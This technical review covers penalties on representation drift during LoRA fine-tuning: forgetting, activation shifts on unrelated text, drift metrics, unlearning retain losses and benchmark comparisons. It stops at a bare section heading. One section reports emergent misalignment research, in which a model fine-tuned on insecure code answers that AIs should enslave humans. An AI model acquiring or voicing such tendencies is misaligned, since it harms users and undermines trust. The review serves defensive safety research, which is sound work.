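# Penalties on representation drift during parameter-efficient fine-tuning

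## What a drift penalty does and what it can cost

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as medical questions with answers or examples of a company's code. The usual training objective measures only how well the model predicts the text in that dataset, but fine-tuning often changes the model's behaviour on other inputs too. A drift penalty is a term added to this objective that grows with the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original one (the reference model) on a chosen set of inputs. Training then balances progress on the task against drift from the reference model. This report covers parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones.

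### How a small adapter reaches unrelated text

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, now the standard parameter-efficient method. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies an incoming vector $x$ and passes on the result. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

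If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in the frozen matrix. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the model at its usual speed, or remove it again and recover the original exactly. Being able to remove the adapter is convenient for a drift penalty, because switching it off gives the reference model at any time.

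An activation is the vector, typically several thousand numbers long, that a transformer model computes for one token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer. The layers share a running vector called the residual stream, which each component reads from and adds to, so a change at one layer reaches every later layer.

A low-rank update can affect unrelated text, because rank limits how many directions the update can respond to and write in but doesn't restrict it to particular subject matter. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so the adapter adds $b\,(a \cdot x)$ to the output. This changes the output only along $b$, but it does so for every input where $a \cdot x$ is nonzero, and there is no reason to expect an activation from a paragraph about gardening to be exactly perpendicular to $a$.

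### Forgetting and emergent misalignment

Forgetting is the loss, during fine-tuning, of ability on tasks outside the fine-tuning data; retention is the ability that remains. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics and tracked its average accuracy on three benchmarks of common sense and school science. After instruction tuning on code, the average was 0.414 with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. LoRA's advantage was much smaller in mathematics, where it ended at 0.567 with rank 256 and full fine-tuning ended at 0.559. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the task equally well, except at high learning rates, where it can forget more. LoRA therefore already limits forgetting to a degree, so a drift penalty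 is worth adding only if it improves on LoRA alone.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which re-examines how robust emergent misalignment is, uses a setup from earlier work in which even a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce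 it.

The two harms may overlap. One explanation for emergent misalignment is that narrow fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. As evidence for this, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that fine-tuning on harmless data also produces a little misalignment. Forgetting is probably only part of the explanation, since Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no alignment training to forget. A drift penalty can help in either case, because a lost ability and a new harmful tendency are both departures from the reference model.

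### The objective and its three choices

In its general form, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the fine-tuned model, $\theta_0$ is the frozen reference, $D$ is the set of inputs on which the trainer measures drift, and $f$ is the read-out, the quantity the trainer wants to keep from changing. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning, and as $\lambda$ grows the model's read-outs on $D$ approach those of the reference. At the first step of LoRA training the two models agree, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. Because the difference is squared, small drift adds little to the loss, and halving the drift cuts the penalty to a quarter.

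**Inputs.** $D$ can be the task's own examples, general text, or stored text from tasks the model learned earlier. Many published penalties measure drift on training inputs, even though the aim of keeping the model as it was elsewhere suggests neutral text, meaning text unrelated to the task. Kaczér and colleagues compute their penalty on the data the model is learning from. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026), which studies a model that retrieves skills for software agents, penalises movement in the embeddings of the correct items in each training batch, and the task loss is moving those same items. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) uses 32 sequences that are held out from training but come from the fine-tuning task. These designs can protect unrelated text only indirectly, so one has to test whether they do.

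The broadest read-out a drift penalty can use is the whole activation, at one layer or several, which penalises movement in every direction. A narrower one is a concept score, a single number for how strongly some concept is present. The simplest way to get one is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, on activations for labelled examples (rude and polite sentences, for instance) and take its output $w \cdot h + b$ as the score. A penalty on this score restricts movement only along $w$, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions, activations can still move freely in the other 4,095.

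A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies thousands of such scores at once. It is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few items from a long dictionary of directions:

$$z = g(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $h$, and $g$ sets most of them to zero for any given input. Each entry is the score of one feature, the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, and $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation. Many features have a recognisable meaning, so a trainer can look through the dictionary and choose what to hold still. People usually fit a probe or an SAE to the reference model, so it may misread activations that have since moved a long way. The model's answers can also get worse while a score stays steady. *Representation Drift in Continual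 Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes found much less forgetting than the fall in accuracy suggested, so the activations still contained the information even though the model's answers had deteriorated.

The third candidate for a read-out is the prediction, a probability for every possible next token. Here the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

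where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two predictions agree on every token and positive otherwise. The order matters. If the reference gives two tokens 50% each and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 with the fine-tuned model as $p$ and 0.51 with the reference as $p$. The KL divergence takes the place of the squared difference in the general formula, and for small changes it behaves much like one.

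The squared difference penalizes both increases and decreases in a concept score $s$ from its reference value $s_0$. A one-sided penalty, $\max(0,\, s - s_0)^2$, penalizes only increases, which suits a harmful concept, where a lower score is not a concern. A penalty with an allowance, $\max(0,\, |s - s_0| - \varepsilon)^2$, is zero until the drift exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the model can adjust freely within a margin the trainer regards as harmless.

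Related methods penalise changes in the weights. Some pull every adapter parameter towards its starting value, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls harder on parameters estimated to be important. These methods don't require measuring drift, but they control it only loosely, because the same weight change moves some activations a lot and others hardly at all. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that a pull towards the pretrained weights delays or prevents the loss of representations. It also reports that a small displacement from those weights is enough to suppress a behaviour, so a model may behave differently even if its weights stay close to the pretrained ones.

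### A toy calculation of the cost

The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose that the adapter can respond to only one input direction, the task's, so that a single number $u$ describes the whole update. At $u = 0$ the model is unchanged and at $u = 1$ it has learned the task completely; the task loss is $(1-u)^2$. The penalised input overlaps the task direction by $c$ (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors), so the update moves the read-out on that input by $cu$. The objective is

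$$(1-u)^2 + \lambda (cu)^2$$

Setting the derivative $-2(1-u) + 2\lambda c^2 u$ to zero gives the best update, $u = 1/(1+\lambda c^2)$. With $\lambda = 10$:

| Overlap $c$ | Best $u$ | Task loss | Drift without penalty | Drift with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 1 (the task input itself) | 0.09 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

How much the penalty reduces learning depends on the overlap. With $c = 0.1$ it barely reduces learning, but it also removes little drift because there was little to remove. With $c = 0.8$ it removes 86% of both the drift and the learning. The two percentages are always equal in this model because drift and learning both scale with $u$, so the trainer could have got the same result by stopping early. Overlap seems to matter in real models too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff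 and colleagues (2026) found that the more an unrelated prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similar their shifts were after fine-tuning.

The one-direction model gives the adapter no choice of direction, and the case for drift penalties rests largely on that choice. An adapter that can respond to two directions can respond only to the part of the task input that the neutral input lacks. For any overlap $c$ below 1, it can then learn the task completely with no drift on the neutral input. This requires an update larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is about 1.005 for an overlap of 0.1 and 1.67 for an overlap of 0.8. At $c = 1$, the task input has no such part, so the adapter can't learn the task without drift on the neutral input. A penalty on the whole activation at the training inputs therefore opposes the learning itself, whereas a penalty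 on neutral inputs opposes only the ways of learning that cause drift on those inputs.

Real cases fall somewhere between the two models. A neutral dataset holds far more token vectors than an activation has dimensions, so an update can rarely be perpendicular to all of them, and some of the trade-off usually remains. Both models also leave out the nonlinear layers downstream, through which a small shift can change the answer and a large one can have little effect. They also treat all drift as equally bad, though some drift is surely more harmful than the rest.

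A drift penalty can use training inputs and still avoid most of the conflict with the task if it measures only what the task doesn't need to change. *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (Kowsar, Medri and colleagues, 2026) does this with SAE features that are active on the task's inputs but outside the set that most affects the task loss.

### Counting the costs

A drift penalty can reduce target-task performance, meaning how well the model does what the fine-tuning was for. The reduction is greatest when the task requires behaviour unlike the reference model's. For example, under the KL penalty of Kaczér and colleagues, the model failed to learn arithmetic with swapped operators, which it learned with ordinary fine-tuning.

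Coherence needs to be checked separately because of how researchers score misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if a judge model rates it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A method that turned harmful answers into gibberish would therefore look like a successful defence to anyone who didn't also check the incoherence rate.

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how the penalty measures drift. A squared distance over thousands of activation entries, a KL divergence and a single concept score differ by orders of magnitude, so a value that works for one is no guide to the value needed for another. Lin and Sun tried five values of $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 1. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), which penalises weights, shows results for strengths from 10 to a million. Each value requires another training run, and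 choosing between the runs requires measuring both task performance and the unintended change.

A drift penalty adds little compute when it uses training inputs. The fine-tuned model processes those inputs anyway, so the penalty adds one forward pass with the adapter off, and Kaczér and colleagues call the overhead negligible. Neutral inputs require more compute because the fine-tuned model has to process them as well, and training has to backpropagate through that pass. This may be partly why so many penalties use the training batch.

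With a fixed set of neutral texts, a trainer can run the reference model once and store its read-outs, which saves compute but uses disk space. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a thousand tokens of text take about 8 megabytes for one layer's activations and 257 megabytes for full predictions, at two bytes per number. If the text comes from earlier tasks, the trainer may no longer have it or may not have permission to keep it.

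Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model which changes less will forget less. In the toy model, a large enough $\lambda$ brings drift arbitrarily close to zero, but not training at all would also prevent drift. A retention score is therefore hard to interpret without the target-task score. One way to compare methods is to plot learning against forgetting for many runs and see which method's curve is higher. Another is to choose settings that give each method about the same target-task loss, then compare retention.

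Lin and Sun took the latter route, and their results give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured the average change in loss on five other benchmarks. Training adapters only in the top layers gave the smallest change, 0.404, compared with 0.680 for their own drift penalty and 0.815 for no protection. But the top-layer run retained more partly because it learned less of the target task, where its loss was 0.924, higher than the penalised run's 0.872.

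## How far fine-tuning moves activations on unrelated text

The toy calculation showed only that an adapter can move activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals on ordinary web text. They found a shift in activations so consistent that one can often identify the training topic from it.

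### Reading the training topic from web text

The measurement itself is simple. Run both models on the same 10,000 web texts, take the middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, subtract, and average over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{ref}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token position, $N$ is 10,000, and the superscripts mark the fine-tuned and reference models. Averaging largely cancels the shifts that differ from text to text and leaves the shift that fine-tuning adds to every text. This shared shift can't depend much on what a particular text is about, because the model has read at most five tokens by position $j$.

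To find out what such a vector means, Minder and colleagues used two existing tools, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope prompts the model with words that are each repeated after an arrow, so that the model learns to repeat. It then replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and records which words the model predicts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". Steering adds a scaled $\bar\delta_j$ at every token while the fine-tuned model answers an ordinary request. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When steered, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat coffee".

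The 33 models were fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, for example that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice that causes emergent misalignment, six had learned to play a guessing game in which they hid a word, and the last was the cat-loving model. At the best token position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and the kind of training.

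As a more objective test, the researchers asked agents built on GPT-5 to work out what each model was trained on. Some agents received the Patchscope words and steered answers, while others could only query the two models. A second model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
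|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Up to 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

Fine-tuning therefore shifts activations on unrelated text, and the shift carries information about the task. We can't tell from these results how large the shift is, because both tools rescale the vector before using it. A small shift that always points the same way would be as readable as a large one.

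The effect also seems to depend on narrow training data. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after ordinary chat training, and weaker traces after training on a broader domain. They suspect overfitting, because a model trained only on documents about baking cakes can lower its loss by representing "cake" regardless of the input.

If that is right, adding other text to the training data should reduce the traces, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition brought the traces down to baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much milder in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

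Data mixing is therefore a serious alternative to a drift penalty on neutral inputs. Both need unrelated text and extra computation on it, but mixing needs neither a reference model nor a read-out. A penalty has to outperform data mixing, not just plain fine-tuning.

### Putting a number on drift

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compares three measures of drift, each computed from the vectors that two versions of a model produce for the same inputs.

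- Shesha, Raju's own measure, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and reports one minus the rank correlation between the two lists.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the patterns of similarity between inputs, giving most weight to the directions in which activations vary most; drift is one minus this similarity.
- Procrustes distance rotates one set of vectors to match the other as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains.

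A typical activation penalty uses the squared difference instead of these measures. If fine-tuning rotated every activation in the same way, all three of these measures would show no drift, but the squared difference could be large. CKA also subtracts the average activation before comparing, so it doesn't register a shift that is identical for every input, the kind that Minder and colleagues isolated.

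Estimates of drift depend a good deal on the measure. Raju compared 23 pairs of models, nearly all a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on 200 short prompts. Average drift was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA, and for the Llama pairs it was 34.0% and 6.5%. A Shesha drift of 25% means that the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances was 0.75, not that activations moved by a quarter of their length. Instruction tuning evidently rearranges a model's representations a lot, even though it leaves hardly any constant shift for an agent to read.

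Raju also measured LoRA changes in 16 language models. At rank 8, increasing the "initialisation scale" from 0.001 to 0.1 raised Shesha drift from 0.06% to 44.2%. At a fixed scale of 0.01, drift was 0.2% at rank 1 and 15.3% at rank 64. These adapters appear to be random, so the results don't justify choosing a small initialisation and a low rank for training.

Raju calls the adapters perturbations and reports no training data, steps or learning rate. Standard LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so the scale of $A$'s starting values changes nothing until training begins. For the scale alone to move activations this much, both matrices must start with nonzero values. If Raju scaled both together, the update grew with the square of the scale, so a hundredfold range in scale produced a ten-thousandfold range in update size. The size of a random product also grows with roughly the square root of the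 rank, so one would expect more drift at higher ranks even without any learning. The experiment shows that bigger random updates move representations further, but it doesn't measure how far a trained adapter drifts, because training determines both the size and the direction of the update.

The paper's correlation of more than 0.92 between drift and lost accuracy calls for the same caution, because it comes from adding random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models (which turn a sentence into a single vector), not from LoRA. More noise increases drift and reduces accuracy, so a rank correlation close to 1 is almost guaranteed. For 15 text-generating models the correlations were 0.90 to 0.92, and Raju's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether those include the LoRA perturbations.

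Similar amounts of drift can also accompany very different outcomes. In the sentence-embedding models, noise that produced 33% Shesha drift reduced accuracy by 5%. Instruction tuning produced 35% drift in Llama-3.2-1B, and people generally instruction-tune models because they prefer the result. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but I don't expect any threshold on total drift to separate damage from useful learning.

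A drift measure can also be too sensitive. Among 124 LoRA perturbations that reduced accuracy by less than 1%, Procrustes distance triggered an alarm in 38.7% of cases and Shesha in 6.5%. Raju attributes the higher rate to tiny movements in many unimportant directions, which add up in the Procrustes mismatch. These movements would also add up in a squared-difference penalty.

Trained adapters show a link between drift and retention, at least in vision. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) reports 80 fine-tuning runs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on two image datasets. Half the runs used LoRA and half trained the whole image encoder. Runs whose attention stayed more broadly spread over the image also kept more accuracy on an unrelated dataset, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.90. But Xia varied the learning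 rate and the training method, and either could change attention and accuracy independently, so Xia treats attention drift as descriptive rather than causal.

### Does the movement do the harm?

Answering this requires changing the activations and seeing how the output changes. Minder and colleagues did this in three small models that had learned false facts. They ran each fine-tuned model alongside its original and replaced each fine-tuned activation's component along their average shift, $\bar\delta$, with the corresponding component from the original, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

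Removing the constant shift made all three models predict worse on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been helping with the task. On web text, the Qwen and Llama models predicted better without it. Gemma got slightly worse, but no more so than when the researchers replaced control directions. They think its activations had moved so far overall that restoring any single direction was disruptive. The constant shift therefore did some harm on unrelated text in two of the three models, but that harm was slightly worse next-token prediction, which is very different from the misaligned answers that many drift penalties aim to prevent.

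Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*. They kept the weights of Gemma 2 2B frozen and adapted the model through its context to label online comments as toxic, threatening and so on. One method searched for a better text instruction, another (prompt tuning) learned vectors to insert at the input, and a third (prefix tuning) learned extra states for every attention layer to attend to. Because the weights were frozen and drift was measured on the task's own inputs, the findings apply to LoRA and unrelated text only by analogy.

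The study's most useful control pads the original prompt to the length of an adapted one, without any optimisation. The padding moved the activations in much the same pattern as the real adaptations did. At layer 18, the average cosine similarity to the unadapted activations was 0.96 with padding, 0.90 with the optimised instruction and 0.50 with prefix tuning. Padding made the model worse at the task even though it moved the activations least, and the biggest improvement came with prefix tuning, which moved them most.

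Aleksandrov and colleagues then tried to reproduce the improvement by shifting the unadapted model's activations directly. Adding the average shift from prefix tuning once, at the end of the prompt, recovered about 2% of the improvement, as did adding a random vector of the same length. Adding the average shift at every generated token recovered only about 9%.

Shifts specific to each comment worked far better. Replacing one adapted model's activation at the end of the prompt, late in the network, with another's closed 83% to 92% of the gap between their next-token predictions. This is less impressive than it sounds because the models could still differ in only the few remaining layers. A more convincing experiment used a linear map trained to predict the correction from the unadapted activation alone. On a 0-to-1 accuracy score, the unadapted model got 0.617, prefix tuning 0.805, and the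 learned corrections 0.765. The best constant correction got 0.543, which is worse than no correction.

I think the tasks explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and Minder and colleagues' finding that the average shift matters. A constant shift can represent one topic everywhere, which helps when all the training documents concern the same false fact. Labelling comments requires different answers for different inputs, which a constant shift can't supply.

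### What a penalty can assume

The squared-difference penalty combines both kinds of movement. If $\delta$ is the activation difference on one input and $\bar\delta$ its average over inputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\delta-\bar\delta\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the constant shift, and the second is the movement that varies between inputs. In Aleksandrov and colleagues' experiments, the constant shift made up 96% to 98% of the total at layer 6 for the three adaptation methods, and 57% to 68% at layer 18. If LoRA drift on neutral text splits similarly, a penalty on early layers would almost entirely penalize the constant shift. That would suit the false-fact models, where this shift is at least part of the problem. It could do little against a harmful tendency that depends on the input, because even a large relative change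 in the smaller term would barely change the loss.

A trainer can reasonably assume that narrow fine-tuning causes some activation drift on unrelated text, which a penalty could reduce. It's much less safe to assume that halving the drift halves the harm, or that the largest changes in activations are the ones that matter. Trainers need to test the model's behaviour to find out whether a penalty worked, because a lower drift score doesn't establish that the harm has decreased.

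The comment-labelling experiments also show that a probe can score poorly on activations that have moved. A probe trained on the unadapted model scored 0.77 to 0.83 on that model's activations but only 0.16 to 0.73 on the adapted models' activations. New probes trained on the adapted models' activations scored 0.74 to 0.80, so the information was still present. A penalty on the old probe's score would therefore have penalized changes in how the model encoded the labels, even where it still had the information. Padding also lowered the old probe's score.

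## Keeping every activation close to the original model

A trainer who doesn't trust a probe can penalise movement of the whole activation instead. This requires no labelled examples and no judgement about which concepts matter, but it restricts harmless movement too. Some of these methods compare the fine-tuned model with the original on general text, and others on the fine-tuning data.

### Retain losses in unlearning

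The plainest version comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Li and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They then tried to remove the biological and security knowledge from two open models with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\lVert h_\theta(x) - (h_{\theta_0}(x) + c\,v)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

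Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer. The first term pushes activations on hazardous documents away from their original values, along a vector $v$ scaled by $c$. The second term, the retain loss, is a drift penalty on general text. Its weight $\alpha$ corresponds to $\lambda$ and stays fixed throughout training. The method trains the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it, without an adapter.

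The paper's first version called the method Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT obtained $v$ by subtracting the model's activations on "You are an expert at..." from those on "You are a novice at...", with a hazardous topic filled in. Later work mostly uses its successor, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as training the model to have random activations on the hazardous text and unchanged ones on the retained text.

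The results below are for CUT. Random guessing scores 25% on the multiple-choice tests. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
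| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

Both models lost nearly all the measured hazardous knowledge but much less of their general ability. Yi-34B's general ability still fell noticeably, by 3.9 points on MMLU and about half a point on MT-Bench.

Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and computing documents as retained text, but the method worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They wanted text clearly different from the hazardous documents so that the model would not relearn what it was meant to lose. This is the overlap problem from the toy calculation.

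Using distant text gave neighbouring subjects weaker protection. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, since a virology exam and a test of hazardous biology cover many of the same facts.

Later work suggests that RMU also did some avoidable damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat, with slightly higher MMLU scores. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods because, when unwanted knowledge overlaps with other knowledge, they perturb activations without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge. This objection is to the forgetting term, whose damage a retain loss can limit only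 on the texts it covers.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) brought the retain loss to LoRA in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They trained an adapter so that activations on harmful text no longer point in their original direction, which interrupts the harmful answer. The retain loss was the unsquared distance $\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert$, computed on ordinary conversations and on harmless requests that sound harmful. It penalizes small drift more strongly than a squared distance would, because its gradient stays the same size as the drift shrinks, while the gradient of a squared distance shrinks too.

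During training, the weight on the harmful-text term fell steadily from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, while the weight on the retain loss rose from zero to $\alpha/2$. Starting the retain loss at zero weight does little harm with LoRA, because at first there is no drift to correct. Zou and colleagues reported that scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%.

### A fixed set of general texts

Unlearning trains a model to change its activations, while ordinary fine-tuning trains it to produce certain answers. For ordinary fine-tuning, the best comparison of penalties on general text comes from *GeRe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). *GeRe* trained Llama-3.1-8B on fifteen tasks in turn, such as rating reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and mixed the same 1,000 general texts into the training for each task.

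The texts are the first 1,000 entries of a file from SlimPajama, a public pretraining dataset, and were not selected for quality. They include an advertisement for offices in Birmingham and a catalogue record for a plant species.

Their penalty, the threshold-based margin (TM) loss, allows each activation entry to move within a range. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the 1,000 texts and record the last layer's activations.
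2. For each of the 4,096 dimensions, calculate the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all tokens, and set two thresholds, $\tau^- = m - \sigma$ and $\tau^+ = m + \sigma$.
3. Classify every recorded value $\bar h$ as low, middle or high. If the values follow a bell curve, about 68% are in the middle.
4. During fine-tuning, penalise the new value $\hat h$ only if it has left its original class, by the distance to the threshold it crossed:

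$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max(\hat h - \tau^-,\, 0) & \text{if } \bar h < \tau^- \\ \max(\hat h - \tau^+,\, 0) + \max(\tau^- - \hat h,\, 0) & \text{if } \tau^- \le \bar h \le \tau^+ \\ \max(\tau^+ - \hat h,\, 0) & \text{if } \bar h > \tau^+ \end{cases}$$

The TM loss is the average of $\ell$ over tokens and dimensions. Suppose a dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A value of 0.2 can rise to 0.9 without penalty, but a rise to 1.4 adds a penalty of 0.4. A value of 2.5 can fall to 1.1 or rise to 10 without penalty. A squared difference would penalise the rise to 0.9 by 0.49 and the fall to 1.1 by 1.96.

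This resembles the penalty with an allowance described earlier, except that how far a value can move depends on where it starts. A value of 0.95 can fall by almost 2 but can hardly rise.

Zhang and colleagues compared the TM loss with three alternatives on the same texts. Two match the last layer's activations exactly, one using the absolute difference (L1) and the other the squared difference (L2). The third is a KL penalty on predictions. To avoid storing a probability for every word in the vocabulary, the researchers stored the last layer's activations and recomputed the original predictions from them during training.

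All the penalised runs also trained on the general texts with the usual next-token prediction. The LoRA adapters had rank 8, made up 0.042% of the model's parameters, and changed only the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others. The table gives MMLU scores and the average accuracy on the fifteen tasks after training on the last one.

| Training | MMLU | Fifteen tasks |
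|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.5% | not trained |
| Tasks only | 55.8% | 73.4% |
| Tasks and general texts | 58.7% | 75.5% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 61.0% | 74.8% |
| The same with L1 | 61.5% | 73.4% |
| The same with L2 | 61.7% | 74.9% |
| The same with TM | 65.3% | 75.1% |
| The same with TM at 100 times the weight | 65.9% | 63.9% |

Fine-tuning on the tasks alone lowered MMLU scores by 10.8 points. Adding the general texts recovered 27% of that loss, adding L2 as well recovered 55%, and adding TM recovered 89%. A drift penalty therefore outperformed data mixing on identical texts here. TM kept MMLU scores 6.7 points higher than mixing alone but lowered task performance by half a point.

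TM's advantage over plain L2 is much less certain. When every batch of 64 examples was guaranteed to contain four general texts, L1 scored 65.2% on MMLU, TM 64.6% and L2 64.5%. L1 and L2 both did slightly better than TM on the tasks. The LoRA runs tested L1 and L2 only at a weight of 1, which may have been too low. In full fine-tuning, raising the L2 weight from 1 to 100 improved MMLU by 5.7 points and task accuracy by 5.1, which put L2 level with TM on MMLU and 1.5 points behind on the tasks.

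*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) cites these experiments as showing that raw L1 or L2 matching is suboptimal, and penalises SAE features instead. The experiments support that conclusion only weakly for LoRA.

The advantage of matching activations over matching predictions also depends on the setting. In full fine-tuning, L2 reached 67.5% on the tasks and the KL penalty only 42.0%. With LoRA the two were nearly equal, except when every batch contained general texts, where L2 led by about 3 points on MMLU and 1 on the tasks. *GeRe* attributes L2's advantage to the finer detail that activations preserve, whereas a few likely tokens dominate a prediction. Consistent with this, the fully fine-tuned models with plain mixing or a KL penalty predicted the general texts better than the activation-matched models but scored lower on MMLU. Good prediction of general text is therefore weak evidence that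 a model has retained its abilities.

Too strong a penalty can lower task accuracy. In the last row of the table, raising the weight on TM a hundredfold improved MMLU by 0.6 points but lowered task accuracy by 11. Adjusting the weight at every step, so that the penalty always equalled the task loss, lowered task accuracy by about as much. In full fine-tuning, each change improved both MMLU and task accuracy. One likely reason is that a small adapter has fewer ways to learn a task, so a strong penalty is more likely to rule out all the good ones.

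At a moderate weight, the penalty made training less sensitive to the learning rate. With TM, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable when the learning rate of the LoRA runs rose tenfold. Without a penalty, it fell towards the 25% expected from guessing, even with the general texts mixed in.

Storage is manageable too. One layer's activations for a thousand texts of at most 562 tokens take up to 4.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. TM needs only the class of each value, which fits in two bits, so storage could fall below 0.6 gigabytes.

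### Penalising drift on the training images

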